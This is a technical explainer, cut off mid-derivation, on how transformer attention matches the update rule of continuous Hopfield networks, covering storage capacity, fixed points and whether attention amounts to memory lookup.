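# Transformer attention as Hopfield memory retrieval, and what fixed points show about memorization

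## Hopfield networks, attention and the question about memorization

A Hopfield network is a mathematical model of memory made of simple connected units. Their joint activity settles into one of several stable patterns, each of which serves as a stored item. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used the model to show how many simple, neuron-like units could together recover a whole memory from a fragment. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, rely on a central operation called attention, which combines information from different parts of a text. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, built a Hopfield network with real-valued units and showed that its update rule has the same formula as attention.

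If attention is memory retrieval, perhaps a transformer answers questions by finding stored material and returning it, without understanding what the material is about. Whether this deflationary reading of language models follows from the result depends on the details of both mechanisms, and on how we define a few terms that people in this debate often use loosely.

### The network of 1982

Hopfield wanted a memory searchable by content instead of by address. His example is a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the complete entry, with journal, volume and page. Ideally, the fragment would still work with the name misspelled "Vannier".

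The network has $N$ units, and each unit $s_i$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but the signed version is now standard and makes the arithmetic easier.) Every pair of units shares a connection with a weight $W_{ij}$, the same in both directions. A pattern $\xi$ is a list of $N$ such values. To store $P$ patterns, one sets the weights to

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}, \qquad W_{ii}=0.$$

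Each pattern raises the weight between two units if they have the same value in that pattern and lowers it if they differ. This rule is called Hebbian after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps make the other fire.

Recall leaves the weights alone and changes only the state. The network starts somewhere, perhaps at a damaged copy of a pattern. One unit, picked at random, takes the sign of its weighted input from all the others:

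$$s_i \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(h_i), \qquad h_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,s_j.$$

Then another unit does the same, and so on until no update changes anything. The process has to stop, because each state has an energy

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j,$$

which is quadratic, meaning that it multiplies the states of units in pairs. The terms that involve unit $i$ add up to $-s_i h_i$. The update gives $s_i$ the same sign as $h_i$, which makes those terms as low as they can be, so a flip lowers the energy by $2|h_i|$ and a unit that stays put leaves it unchanged. With only $2^N$ possible states, the descent must end at a local minimum.

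A network of four units is small enough to run by hand. Let the single stored pattern be $(+1,-1,+1,-1)$. The rule puts a weight of $+\tfrac14$ between units 1 and 3 and between units 2 and 4, and $-\tfrac14$ between all other pairs. Now flip the fourth unit, so that the network starts at $(+1,-1,+1,+1)$, and update that unit:

$$h_4 = \left(-\tfrac14\right)(+1) + \left(+\tfrac14\right)(-1) + \left(-\tfrac14\right)(+1) = -\tfrac34.$$

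The sign is negative, so unit 4 goes back to $-1$ and the pattern is restored. The energy has dropped from $0$ to $-\tfrac32$. The order of updates does not matter here because the inputs to units 1, 2 and 3 in the damaged state are $+\tfrac14$, $-\tfrac14$ and $+\tfrac14$, which have the same signs as the values those units already have.

With two units flipped, the first update determines where the network settles. With three flipped, it settles at $(-1,+1,-1,+1)$, the pattern with every sign reversed, which was never stored. Seung (2002), in *The Hopfield model*, gives the general rule for one stored pattern: updates can only increase the state's agreement with the pattern if they already agree on more than half the units, and can only reduce it if they agree on fewer than half. The reversed pattern is stable because reversing every sign leaves the energy unchanged.

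### Capacity, and what happens beyond it

When a network stores many patterns in the same weights, they interfere with one another. If the state exactly matches one stored pattern, the input to each unit is a signal of size about 1 with the correct sign, plus noise from all the other patterns. For random patterns, the noise has a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{P/N}$. A unit flips wrongly when the noise outweighs the signal, which happens to about four units in a thousand on the first pass at $P = 0.138N$. Seung points out that these few wrong flips can set off an avalanche of others.

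Hopfield estimated from simulations that a network of $N$ units can store about $0.15N$ patterns. With 100 units and 5 patterns, the patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to quite different states. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated the limit for very large networks with random patterns as 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns for a thousand units. Even at this limit, only about 1.5% of the units in a recalled state are wrong. Amit and colleagues expected a more refined calculation to raise the 0.138 figure slightly, and *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) puts it at 0.144. If recall must have no errors, the limit falls to about $N/(2\ln N)$ patterns, or roughly 72 for a thousand units.

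Beyond the limit, the stable states near all the stored patterns, old and new, disappear together. Physicists call this the blackout catastrophe. The remaining stable states do not particularly resemble any stored pattern.

How catastrophic this is depends on what one measures. In *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, Clark (2025) found that in networks with graded units above capacity, a state can still pass very close to a stored pattern before drifting away. The energy minimum is gone, but a region of slow movement remains near where it was. Hopfield had seen a cruder sign of this. When he loaded 500 patterns into 100 units, none of the patterns was stable, yet the rate at which units initially flipped still mostly separated familiar starting states from unfamiliar ones. So a network can carry usable information about a pattern without having a stable state at that pattern.

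A network can also have stable states that match no stored pattern, even well below capacity. These spurious states include the mirror images of stored patterns and mixtures, such as the state in which each unit takes the majority value among three patterns. When Hopfield started a network of 30 units and 5 patterns from random states, about 85% of the runs ended in assigned memories (he counted the mirror images among these), 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Trained generative models also have a version of spurious states.

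### Attention from the beginning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The original transformer, designed for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), uses vectors with 512 entries. A token's vector alone holds little information about context. The token "it" could refer to almost anything, so the model needs a way to bring in information from the rest of the sentence.

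Attention does this with three further vectors per token, each the product of the token's vector and a matrix that the model acquired in training. The query is the vector that the layer compares with other tokens. The key is the vector that a token supplies for that comparison, and the value is what the token contributes to the result. For a given query, the layer takes the dot product with every key (multiply matching entries, then add), which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all queries at once,

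$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. The softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is a blend of the three tokens' values in which the first has the most weight. If the scores are multiplied by 5, the weights become roughly 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, and the output is almost exactly the first token's value. Such a multiplier is called the inverse temperature, $\beta$. In a transformer, dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is equivalent to setting $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$.

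The matrices stay fixed after training, but an ordinary self-attention layer computes new keys and values from the text the model is processing. A transformer also contains much more than this formula. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each attention layer, and followed them with a feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

Attention takes the terms "key" and "value" from databases, and it is often explained by comparison with them. *Learning to Unknot* (2020) describes an ordinary database as finding the key identical to the query and returning the value stored under it. Attention instead measures how similar the query is to each key and returns a weighted sum of the values. Described this way, attention already resembles retrieval, even without the connection to Hopfield networks.

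### The terms of the dispute

A fixed point is a state that an update leaves unchanged. The square-root key on a calculator has two, 0 and 1, because each is its own square root. If you enter 0.01 and press the key repeatedly, the display shows 0.1, 0.316, 0.562 and so on towards 1, and every other positive number ends up there too. So 1 is an attractor, a stable fixed point to which nearby states move under repeated updates, while 0 is a fixed point that repels nearby states. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) state in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* that a fixed point is an attractor if all eigenvalues of the update's Jacobian there (the matrix of its derivatives) are below one in absolute value, which means that the update shrinks small deviations over time. The slope of the square root at 1 is one half, so near 1 each press roughly halves the remaining error.

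An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. River basins have the same structure, since where rain falls determines which river carries it away.

Memorization means returning a training example exactly or almost exactly, as a pupil might recite a poem word for word. Generalization means giving correct output for cases that were not in the training data, as when a child who has practised addition correctly adds two numbers they have never added before.

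Lookup produces an answer by finding the stored item that best matches the query, then returning it or whatever is attached to it. People do this with the contacts list on a phone. A world model is an internal representation of the process that produces the data, good enough to support correct predictions in new situations. For example, someone who knows a town's layout, rather than only a list of turns, can find a detour when a road closes.

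Memorization and generalization therefore describe a system's outputs. We can identify either by comparing those outputs with the training data and the right answers, without examining how the system works. Lookup and world models are accounts of how a system produces its outputs, and the same output is often compatible with both. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences. The program is perfectly accurate, but it would be odd to say it has a model of the game.

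Lookup also does not always go with memorization. An estate agent who prices a house by looking up the most similar recent sale may get the right price for a house that has never been on the market. Conversely, a chess player who chooses a move by understanding the position may pick one that is already in the opening books.

*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, a 2026 paper, deals with networks that fit noisy training data perfectly at the expense of generalization. This is a looser sense of "memorization" than returning a stored example. The internal representations of these networks can support better generalization than their outputs show. The experiments did not include transformers, but they are a good reason not to infer a network's mechanism from its behaviour alone.

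### The argument from Hopfield networks to lookup

With these terms in place, the deflationary reading becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Attention performs a Hopfield update.
2. The fixed points of a Hopfield network are stored patterns.
3. Returning stored patterns is lookup.

Therefore, a transformer looks things up and does not model the world.

Premise 1 rests on the result of Ramsauer and colleagues, which later work repeats. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes the two update rules as exactly equivalent in mathematical structure. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) specifies the simplest case, a single attention head with identity matrices in place of the learned projections. Premise 2 states what Hopfield designed the network to do and what the four-unit example did when one unit was wrong. Premise 3 applies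 the definition of lookup. The conclusion also requires two assumptions that usually go unstated: that what holds for attention holds for the whole transformer, and that a system that looks things up does not also model the world.

If the argument is sound, interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, could explain a transformer largely by cataloguing its stored items and working out which queries reach them. In *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) hope that the theory of associative memory will help to interpret transformers, although they use "memory" for any local minimum of the energy, including minima that match no single training example. Fumero and colleagues have tried a related method on vision models. They start from random noise, apply the model's encoding and decoding steps repeatedly, and treat the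 attractors they reach as a summary of what the weights contain.

If the argument fails, researchers who catalogue stored items could miss the computation that matters, and they should look for internal variables that track the state of the world. Some models do have such variables. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites Othello-GPT, a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, as evidence that predicting the next token can produce a representation of the world the tokens describe.

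Li and colleagues report heated conversations on this subject in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. They connect the question to safety and reliability because high scores on today's test cases don't show how a system will behave on different ones. For example, a table of tic-tac-toe games is no help on a larger board.

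## The continuous Hopfield network: its energy, update rule and capacity

Premise 1 concerns a network that differs from Hopfield's original in two ways. Its energy drops more steeply near a stored pattern, and its units hold real numbers instead of only +1 or −1. Researchers made these changes between 2016 and 2020, starting with the steeper energy, which accounts for most of the gain in capacity.

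### From squares to higher powers

If we put the Hebbian weights into the 1982 energy, it becomes a sum over patterns. Apart from constants,

$$E = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} F(\xi^{\mu}\cdot s), \qquad F(x)=x^2.$$

The dot product $\xi^\mu\cdot s$ is the overlap between the state and pattern $\mu$. It equals $N$ when they agree on every unit and is typically about $\sqrt N$ in size when the two are random and unrelated.

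*Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) kept this form but replaced the square with a higher power, $F(x)=x^n$. Krotov and Hopfield attributed the old network's low capacity to several patterns contributing amounts of the same order to the energy. As the state approaches one pattern, the energy falls too slowly for that pattern to stand out.

Their smallest example is the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), whose output is $+1$ when two inputs differ and $-1$ when they match. We can store the four rows of its truth table as patterns in a network of three units: $(-1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$. The correct row $(1,1,-1)$ has an overlap of 3 with itself and $-1$ with each of the others. The incorrect state $(1,1,1)$ has overlaps of $-3$, 1, 1 and 1 with the four rows. The squares of the overlaps add up to 12 in both cases, so squaring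 gives the right and wrong answers the same energy. The cubes add up to 24 for the correct row and $-24$ for the incorrect state, giving energies of $-24$ and $+24$. With cubes, a network that holds the two inputs fixed will settle on the right output, even though it stores more patterns than it has units.

For large networks, Krotov and colleagues derive the capacity by comparing signal with noise, as in the 1982 network. Each pattern pushes a unit towards its own value with a strength of roughly the overlap to the power $n-1$ (the derivative of $F$, without the constant). A pattern that the state matches exactly pushes with strength $N^{n-1}$, while an unrelated pattern pushes in a random direction with a strength of about $N^{(n-1)/2}$. With 100 units, that is a ratio of 10 to 1 for squares, 100 to 1 for cubes and 1,000 to 1 for fourth powers. Steeper interactions reduce interference because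 they magnify the difference between a large overlap and a small one, so it takes many more unrelated patterns to outweigh the right one.

The pushes from $P$ unrelated patterns partly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(2n-3)!!\,P\,N^{n-1}}$, where $(2n-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. If the signal must be $z$ times as large as this noise, then

$$P_{\max} = \frac{N^{n-1}}{z^2\,(2n-3)!!}.$$

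Setting $z$ to about 2.58 gives each unit a 0.5% chance of flipping wrongly. For $n=2$, the capacity is then $0.15N$, which is Hopfield's own estimate. For recall without errors, Krotov and Hopfield replace $z^2$ with $2\ln N$. The formulas hold for large networks, so the figures below for 100 units are rough. The last row covers the next step.

| Interaction $F(x)$ | Capacity grows like | 100 units, 0.5% errors | 100 units, no errors |
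|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | $N$ | 15 | 11 |
| $x^3$ | $N^2$ | 500 | 360 |
| $x^4$ | $N^3$ | 10,000 | 7,200 |
| $e^x$ | $2^{N/2}$ | | about $10^{15}$ |

The extra capacity requires more weights. A cubic energy multiplies the states of units in threes, so the network needs a weight for every triple of units, and the number of weights grows like $N^3$. The information stored per weight therefore stays at about the same order as before. Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025), in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, found that the capacity still grew like $N^{n-1}$, with a smaller constant factor, when they added noise to the weights, clipped them or deleted some of them.

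The patterns in such a network can be learned instead of copied from training examples. Krotov and Hopfield also trained networks of this type to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set with 60,000 training images. Each network started with 2,000 random patterns, and training adjusted them to reduce the classification error. At low powers, many patterns contributed to each answer and a single pattern did not look like a digit, while at high powers the best-matching pattern dominated and the patterns became prototypes of whole digits. The steepness of the energy therefore affects what a trained network stores as well as how much.

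### The exponential interaction

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, used $F(x)=e^x$, which in effect lets the power go to infinity. They proved that the network can store $e^{\alpha N}$ random patterns for any $\alpha$ below $\tfrac12\ln 2$, in the sense that the probability that every pattern is a fixed point approaches one as $N$ grows. The limit on the number of patterns is therefore $2^{N/2}$, the square root of the number of possible states.

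One might expect a memory that full to correct no errors at all. Demircigil and colleagues proved otherwise for damaged patterns in which a random fraction $\varrho$ of the units is wrong. Updating each unit once restores the pattern, with a probability that again approaches one, provided that

$$\alpha < \tfrac12 I(1-2\varrho), \qquad I(x)=\tfrac12\big[(1+x)\ln(1+x)+(1-x)\ln(1-x)\big].$$

For 100 units, the condition allows about $10^{15}$ patterns if there are no errors to correct, 100 million if 10% of the units are wrong, and only about 700 if 25% are wrong. This tradeoff explains an apparent disagreement between Ramsauer and colleagues, who write that the radius of attraction vanishes in this model, and Demircigil and colleagues, who describe basins almost as large as those of the standard network. The network can't correct any errors at the limit of $2^{N/2}$ patterns, but it can correct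 errors in a fixed fraction of its units if the number of patterns grows at any lower exponential rate.

The exponential energy has no compact table of weights, so the straightforward way to run the network is to store every pattern and compare the state with each one. Lucibello and Mézard (2023) point out in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* that this takes an exponential number of operations near capacity. Keeping the patterns separate makes the mechanism look much more like lookup than in the 1982 network, which blends them together in its weights so that one cannot simply read them off.

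### An energy for real-valued states

Training by gradient descent requires functions that change smoothly, but binary units change in jumps, so Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential energy to real-valued states. In their notation, $\xi$ is the state, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the patterns, and $X$ is the matrix whose columns are the patterns. Unlike in Hopfield's notation, $N$ is the number of patterns, and $d$, the number of entries in each pattern, is the size of the network.

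They took the logarithm of the sum of exponentials and added a quadratic term:

$$E(\xi) = -\mathrm{lse}(\beta, X^{T}\xi) + \tfrac12\,\xi^{T}\xi + C, \qquad \mathrm{lse}(\beta, X^{T}\xi) = \frac1\beta \ln\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta x_i^{T}\xi}.$$

The function lse (log-sum-exp) is a smooth version of the maximum. Its value lies between the largest overlap and that overlap plus $(\ln N)/\beta$. On its own, $-\mathrm{lse}$ would have no minimum, because a real-valued state could lower it without limit by growing longer in the direction of a pattern. The term $\tfrac12\xi^T\xi$ prevents this by penalising length. The problem does not arise for binary states, which all have the same length. The constant $C=\beta^{-1}\ln N+\tfrac12M^2$, where $M$ is the length of the longest pattern, keeps the energy from going below zero and does not affect the dynamics.

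When all patterns have the same length, the energy takes a form that is easier to picture:

$$E(\xi) = -\frac1\beta\ln\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert x_i-\xi\rVert^2}\Big).$$

Each term in the sum is a bell-shaped bump around one pattern, with a width of $1/\sqrt\beta$. The energy is low where the sum is large. When $\beta$ is large, the bumps are narrow and each pattern has its own well. As $\beta$ decreases, the bumps widen and overlap, and the wells merge.

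### Deriving the update

The derivation uses the concave-convex procedure, a method for minimising the sum of a convex function (curving upwards) and a concave function (curving downwards). Each step replaces the concave function with a straight-line approximation at the current point, then minimises the resulting sum exactly to find the starting point for the next step.

Write the energy as $E = E_1 + E_2$, with $E_1 = \tfrac12\xi^T\xi + C$ and $E_2=-\mathrm{lse}(\beta,X^T\xi)$. The quadratic $E_1$ is convex. For $E_2$ we need the gradient of lse. Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum of exponentials in the denominator, and differentiating each exponential brings down a factor $\beta x_i$, whose $\beta$ cancels the $1/\beta$ in front:

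$$\nabla\,\mathrm{lse} = \frac{\sum_i x_i\,e^{\beta x_i^T\xi}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j^T\xi}} = Xp, \qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^T\xi).$$

This is where the softmax comes from. Differentiating once more gives

$$\nabla^2\,\mathrm{lse} = \beta\,X\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^T\big)X^T,$$

which is $\beta$ times the covariance matrix of the patterns when pattern $i$ has probability $p_i$. A variance is never negative, so lse is convex and $E_2=-\mathrm{lse}$ is concave.

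A concave function never rises above its tangent. If $\xi^t$ is the current state and $p^t$ its softmax weights, then for every $\xi$

$$E_2(\xi) \le E_2(\xi^t) - (\xi-\xi^t)^T Xp^t.$$

Adding $E_1(\xi)$ to both sides produces an upper bound on the whole energy:

$$E(\xi)\;\le\; E_C(\xi,\xi^t) = \tfrac12\xi^T\xi + C + E_2(\xi^t) - (\xi-\xi^t)^TXp^t.$$

The bound touches the true energy at $\xi=\xi^t$. As a function of $\xi$ it is a simple bowl, so it has one minimum, where its gradient $\xi - Xp^t$ is zero. Moving there is the update:

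$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^T\xi).$$

The new state is an average of the patterns, weighted by how well each one matches the old state. Lucibello and Mézard describe the same rule as gradient descent on $E$ with a step size of one, since the gradient of $E$ is $\xi - Xp$.

The energy cannot rise because of three comparisons in a row:

$$E(\xi^{t+1}) \;\le\; E_C(\xi^{t+1},\xi^t) \;\le\; E_C(\xi^t,\xi^t) \;=\; E(\xi^t).$$

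The bound is never below the energy, and the two are equal at the old state. The new state minimises the bound, so its energy is no higher than the old state's. Because the bound is quadratic with a curvature of one in every direction, it drops by half the squared distance that the state moves. The energy drops by at least as much, so it stays constant only if the state does not move.

### Three patterns in the plane

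With the patterns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, the starting query $(0.8, 0.3)$ is closest to the first. Its dot products with the patterns are 0.8, 0.3 and $-0.8$.

With $\beta=8$, the softmax receives 6.4, 2.4 and $-6.4$. It returns weights of about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.000003, so the new state is

$$0.982\,(1,0) + 0.018\,(0,1) + 0.000003\,(-1,0) \approx (0.982,\ 0.018).$$

The next update gives about $(0.9996, 0.0004)$. The energy falls from 0.200 to 0.1376 and then to 0.1373. Further updates change very little, and the process ends near $(0.9997, 0.0003)$. This is very close to the first pattern but not exactly on it, because the other patterns always have a little weight.

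With $\beta=1$, the same query gives weights of 0.553, 0.335 and 0.112. The first pattern still has the most weight, but the new state is about $(0.441, 0.335)$, further from the first pattern than the query was. The next two updates give $(0.253, 0.389)$ and $(0.145, 0.417)$. The iteration ends near $(0, 0.436)$, where the weights are 0.436 for the second pattern and 0.282 for each of the others. The first and third patterns cancel out, leaving a blend that matches no stored pattern. The energy again fell at every update, from 0.571 to 0.428, so energy descent does not ensure that the network retrieves a stored pattern. The bumps in this example have a width of 0.35 at $\beta=8$ and 1 at $\beta=1$, and the first two patterns are only 1.41 apart.

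### Theorems 1 to 5

Ramsauer and colleagues prove five theorems about the network under increasingly strong assumptions. Theorems 1 and 2 concern convergence and hold for any patterns and any positive $\beta$. By Theorem 1, the energy converges to its value at some fixed point, which alone would allow the state to keep moving among points of equal energy. By Theorem 2, the steps also shrink to zero, and the states can accumulate only at stationary points, where the gradient is zero. If only finitely many stationary points have the final energy, the state converges to one of them.

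A stationary point may be a saddle instead of a minimum. At $\beta=8$ the three-pattern network has a saddle close to $(0.5,0.5)$, and a query exactly on the boundary between the basins of the first two patterns would converge to it. A query even slightly off the boundary would move toward one of the two patterns instead.

The remaining theorems depend on a definition of "stored". Each pattern $x_i$ has a sphere around it, and no two spheres overlap. The pattern is stored if its sphere contains a single fixed point $x_i^*$ and every state in the sphere converges to it. The network retrieves the pattern when the updates bring the state within a chosen tolerance of $x_i^*$. The fixed point need not coincide with the pattern, so the network at $\beta=8$ stores $(1,0)$ even though the fixed point is about 0.0005 away. At $\beta=1$ it does not store that pattern.

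Theorem 3 is the capacity result. It assumes patterns drawn at random from a sphere of radius $K\sqrt{d-1}$. With probability $1-p$, the number of patterns that the network can store is at least

$$N \ge \sqrt{p}\;c^{\frac{d-1}{4}}.$$

(Here $p$ is a chosen probability of failure, not the vector of softmax weights.) The base $c$ depends on the settings:

$$c=\frac{b}{W_0(e^{a}\,b)},\qquad a=\frac{2}{d-1}\Big(1+\ln\big(2\beta K^2p(d-1)\big)\Big),\qquad b=\frac{2K^2\beta}{5},$$

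where $W_0(y)$ is the number $w$ that solves $we^w=y$. The theorem also requires $c$ to be large enough for the bound to reach two patterns.

Ramsauer and colleagues give two settings, both with $\beta=1$ and $p=0.001$. For $d=20$ and $K=3$, $c$ is about 3.155 and $c^{19/4}$ is about 234. Multiplying by $\sqrt{0.001}\approx0.032$ gives a bound of about 7 patterns. For $d=75$ and $K=1$, $c$ is about 1.372 and the bound is about 11 patterns. At the classical figure of 0.138 patterns per unit, a network of 75 units would store about 10.

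The guarantee is unimpressive at these sizes, but it is interesting for how fast it grows with $d$. If we keep the second setting and raise $d$ to 750, the bound exceeds $10^{22}$ patterns, whereas the classical figure rises only to about 100.

Theorems 4 and 5 concern a single update. They depend on the separation of a pattern from the others,

$$\Delta_i = x_i^Tx_i - \max_{j\ne i} x_i^Tx_j,$$

which for patterns of equal length is half the squared distance to the nearest neighbour. Theorem 4 bounds the distance from the updated state to the fixed point $x_i^*$, and Theorem 5 bounds its distance to the pattern itself:

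$$\lVert \xi^{\text{new}}-x_i\rVert \le 2(N-1)\,M\,\exp\!\Big(-\beta\big(\Delta_i - 2M\max\{\lVert\xi-x_i\rVert,\lVert x_i^*-x_i\rVert\}\big)\Big).$$

Both bounds shrink exponentially as the separation grows. This is because the Jacobian of the update, which is also the second derivative of lse, equals $\beta$ times the covariance of the patterns under the softmax weights. When one pattern has nearly all the weight, this covariance is almost zero, so the update sends a neighbourhood of queries to nearly the same point. In the example at $\beta=8$, each further update near the fixed point removes more than 99% of the remaining error.

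"Well separated" is a strong condition, however. In the example, $\Delta_1=1$, $M=1$, and the query is 0.36 away from the first pattern. For $\beta=8$, Theorem 5 bounds the error after one update by 0.43, while the actual error is 0.025. Theorem 4 bounds the error only by about 10 times the original distance, so it doesn't guarantee any progress. For $\beta=1$, the bound from Theorem 5 is about 3, which is more than the distance between any two of the patterns. The one-step retrieval result therefore applies to queries that start close to a pattern with no near neighbours, where $\beta$ sets the scale for both distances.

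### Exact thresholds

Lucibello and Mézard used methods from statistical physics to calculate the storage threshold itself, not just a lower bound, in the limit of large $d$. They consider $N=e^{\alpha d}$ random patterns with an average squared length of $d$, and ask how large $\alpha$ can be.

For patterns with independent Gaussian entries, the energy at a stored pattern contains a term of about $e^{\beta d}$ from that pattern and $e^{\alpha d}$ terms from the others, which average $e^{\beta^2 d/2}$ each. When $d$ is large, the contribution with the larger exponent dominates, so the pattern is retrievable when $\beta > \alpha+\beta^2/2$, or $\alpha<\beta-\beta^2/2$. This limit on $\alpha$ rises to $\tfrac12$ at $\beta=1$. Above $\beta=1$, the average is no longer a good guide because a few exceptionally large terms dominate it. The full calculation shows that the limit stays at $\tfrac12$.

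This is the threshold for a typical pattern. Retrieving every pattern is harder, because some of the exponentially many patterns will be harder to retrieve than a typical one. For Gaussian patterns at large $\beta$, Lucibello and Mézard can show only that the network retrieves every pattern at $\alpha=\tfrac14\ln2$, or $2^{d/4}$ patterns instead of $e^{d/2}$. Gaussian patterns vary in length, so a long pattern can have a larger dot product with a short one than the short one has with itself.

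On a sphere all patterns have the same length and the two thresholds coincide. At $\beta=1$ Lucibello and Mézard's formulas give $\alpha\approx0.62$, whereas the growth rate in Theorem 3 for $K=1$ is only about 0.07. For $d=75$ a rate of 0.62 would mean roughly $10^{20}$ patterns instead of 11. That number is extrapolated from infinite size, since nobody can simulate a memory with so many patterns. In the small networks they simulated, the trend agreed reasonably well with the theory. Raising $\beta$ increases the capacity on the sphere without limit, as $\alpha\approx\tfrac12\ln\beta$, but the basins become very small.

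Lucibello and Mézard also estimated the size of the basins, measured as the largest angle between a random query and a pattern at which one update still retrieves the pattern. When the number of patterns is far below capacity, the cosine of this angle is $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$. With 1,000 patterns in 1,000 dimensions, the angle is about 83°. They conjecture that this one-step region is the whole basin. Proving this would require following the state over many updates, and Clark lists extending his method to exponential models as an open problem.

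Another of their results matters more for transformers, because attention divides its scores by the square root of the dimension, so $\beta$ shrinks as $d$ grows. If $\beta=\tilde\beta/\sqrt d$ and the patterns still have an average squared length of $d$, the capacity is $e^{\tilde\beta\sqrt d}$. This grows faster than any power of $d$ but much more slowly than an exponential. With $d=64$ and $\tilde\beta=1$, it is about 3,000 patterns. So "exponential capacity" describes a network with a fixed $\beta$. An attention layer could match it only if training lengthened the keys and queries enough to offset the division.

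### Patterns that resemble one another

All these capacity results assume random, independent patterns, and real data are correlated. Images of the digit 3 overlap heavily with one another, for instance. Schimmenti and Ciarchi (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory for the Equilibria of Modern Hopfield Networks*, calculated how sharp the softmax has to be for such data. At low $\beta$ the network has a single fixed point, a blend of all the patterns. If the patterns average to zero, this even blend becomes unstable at

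$$\beta_c = \frac{N}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between patterns. The formula says that $\beta_c$ is one divided by the variance of the patterns in the direction in which they vary most. Patterns bunched closely together therefore need a sharper softmax. Schimmenti and Ciarchi found that their theory predicted the transitions in networks storing MNIST digits, and that $\beta_c$ remained a good estimate when the even blend was not exactly a fixed point.

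Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025), in *The Capacity of Modern Hopfield Networks under the Data Manifold Hypothesis*, extended the exact capacity calculation to patterns generated from a smaller number of hidden variables, so that all patterns lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the full space. The capacity threshold then depends on the ratio of hidden variables to visible dimensions. They also proved that, for a linear manifold with unlimited data points, the manifold itself becomes the only attractor. No single example has its own attractor in this limit, so Premise 2, that the fixed points are stored patterns, fails.

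Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks*, tested a binary relative of these networks on real data. The network stores associations between several groups of units, so a cue in one group retrieves a different target in another. Its capacity remained exponential for correlated patterns, although it fell as their underlying manifold shrank. In one experiment, the cues were the two chains of a T-cell receptor, a protein that immune cells use to detect infections, and the target was the fragment that the receptor recognises. In another, the network matched users' written requests to what they wanted.

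The network recalled the stored receptor pairs almost without error. It scored only 0.11 on receptors it had not stored, though this was still several times better than chance, and 0.58 on new written requests. Agliari and colleagues attribute the difference to how the data were encoded, not to the subject matter, and conclude that exponential storage and strong generalization are separate capabilities. So a large capacity is not evidence that a network of this family can handle new cases.

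## How the update rule becomes attention, and where the match ends

Ramsauer and colleagues obtain attention from the Hopfield update by substitution.

### From patterns to keys

Let $y_1,\dots,y_N$ be the vectors of $N$ tokens, and let $r$ be the vector of the token that the layer is updating. The keys take the place of the patterns, and the query takes the place of the state:

$$x_i = W_K^T y_i, \qquad \xi = W_Q^T r.$$

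Both matrices produce vectors of length $d_k$, so we can take dot products between them. Transformers write vectors as rows. With the keys as the rows of $K$ and the query as the row $q$, the update $\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^T\xi)$ becomes

$$q^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\,qK^T)\,K.$$

To update many queries at once, we stack them as the rows of a matrix $Q$. We then set $\beta$ to $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ and multiply the result by a matrix $W_V$:

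$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)K\,W_V = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad V = K\,W_V.$$

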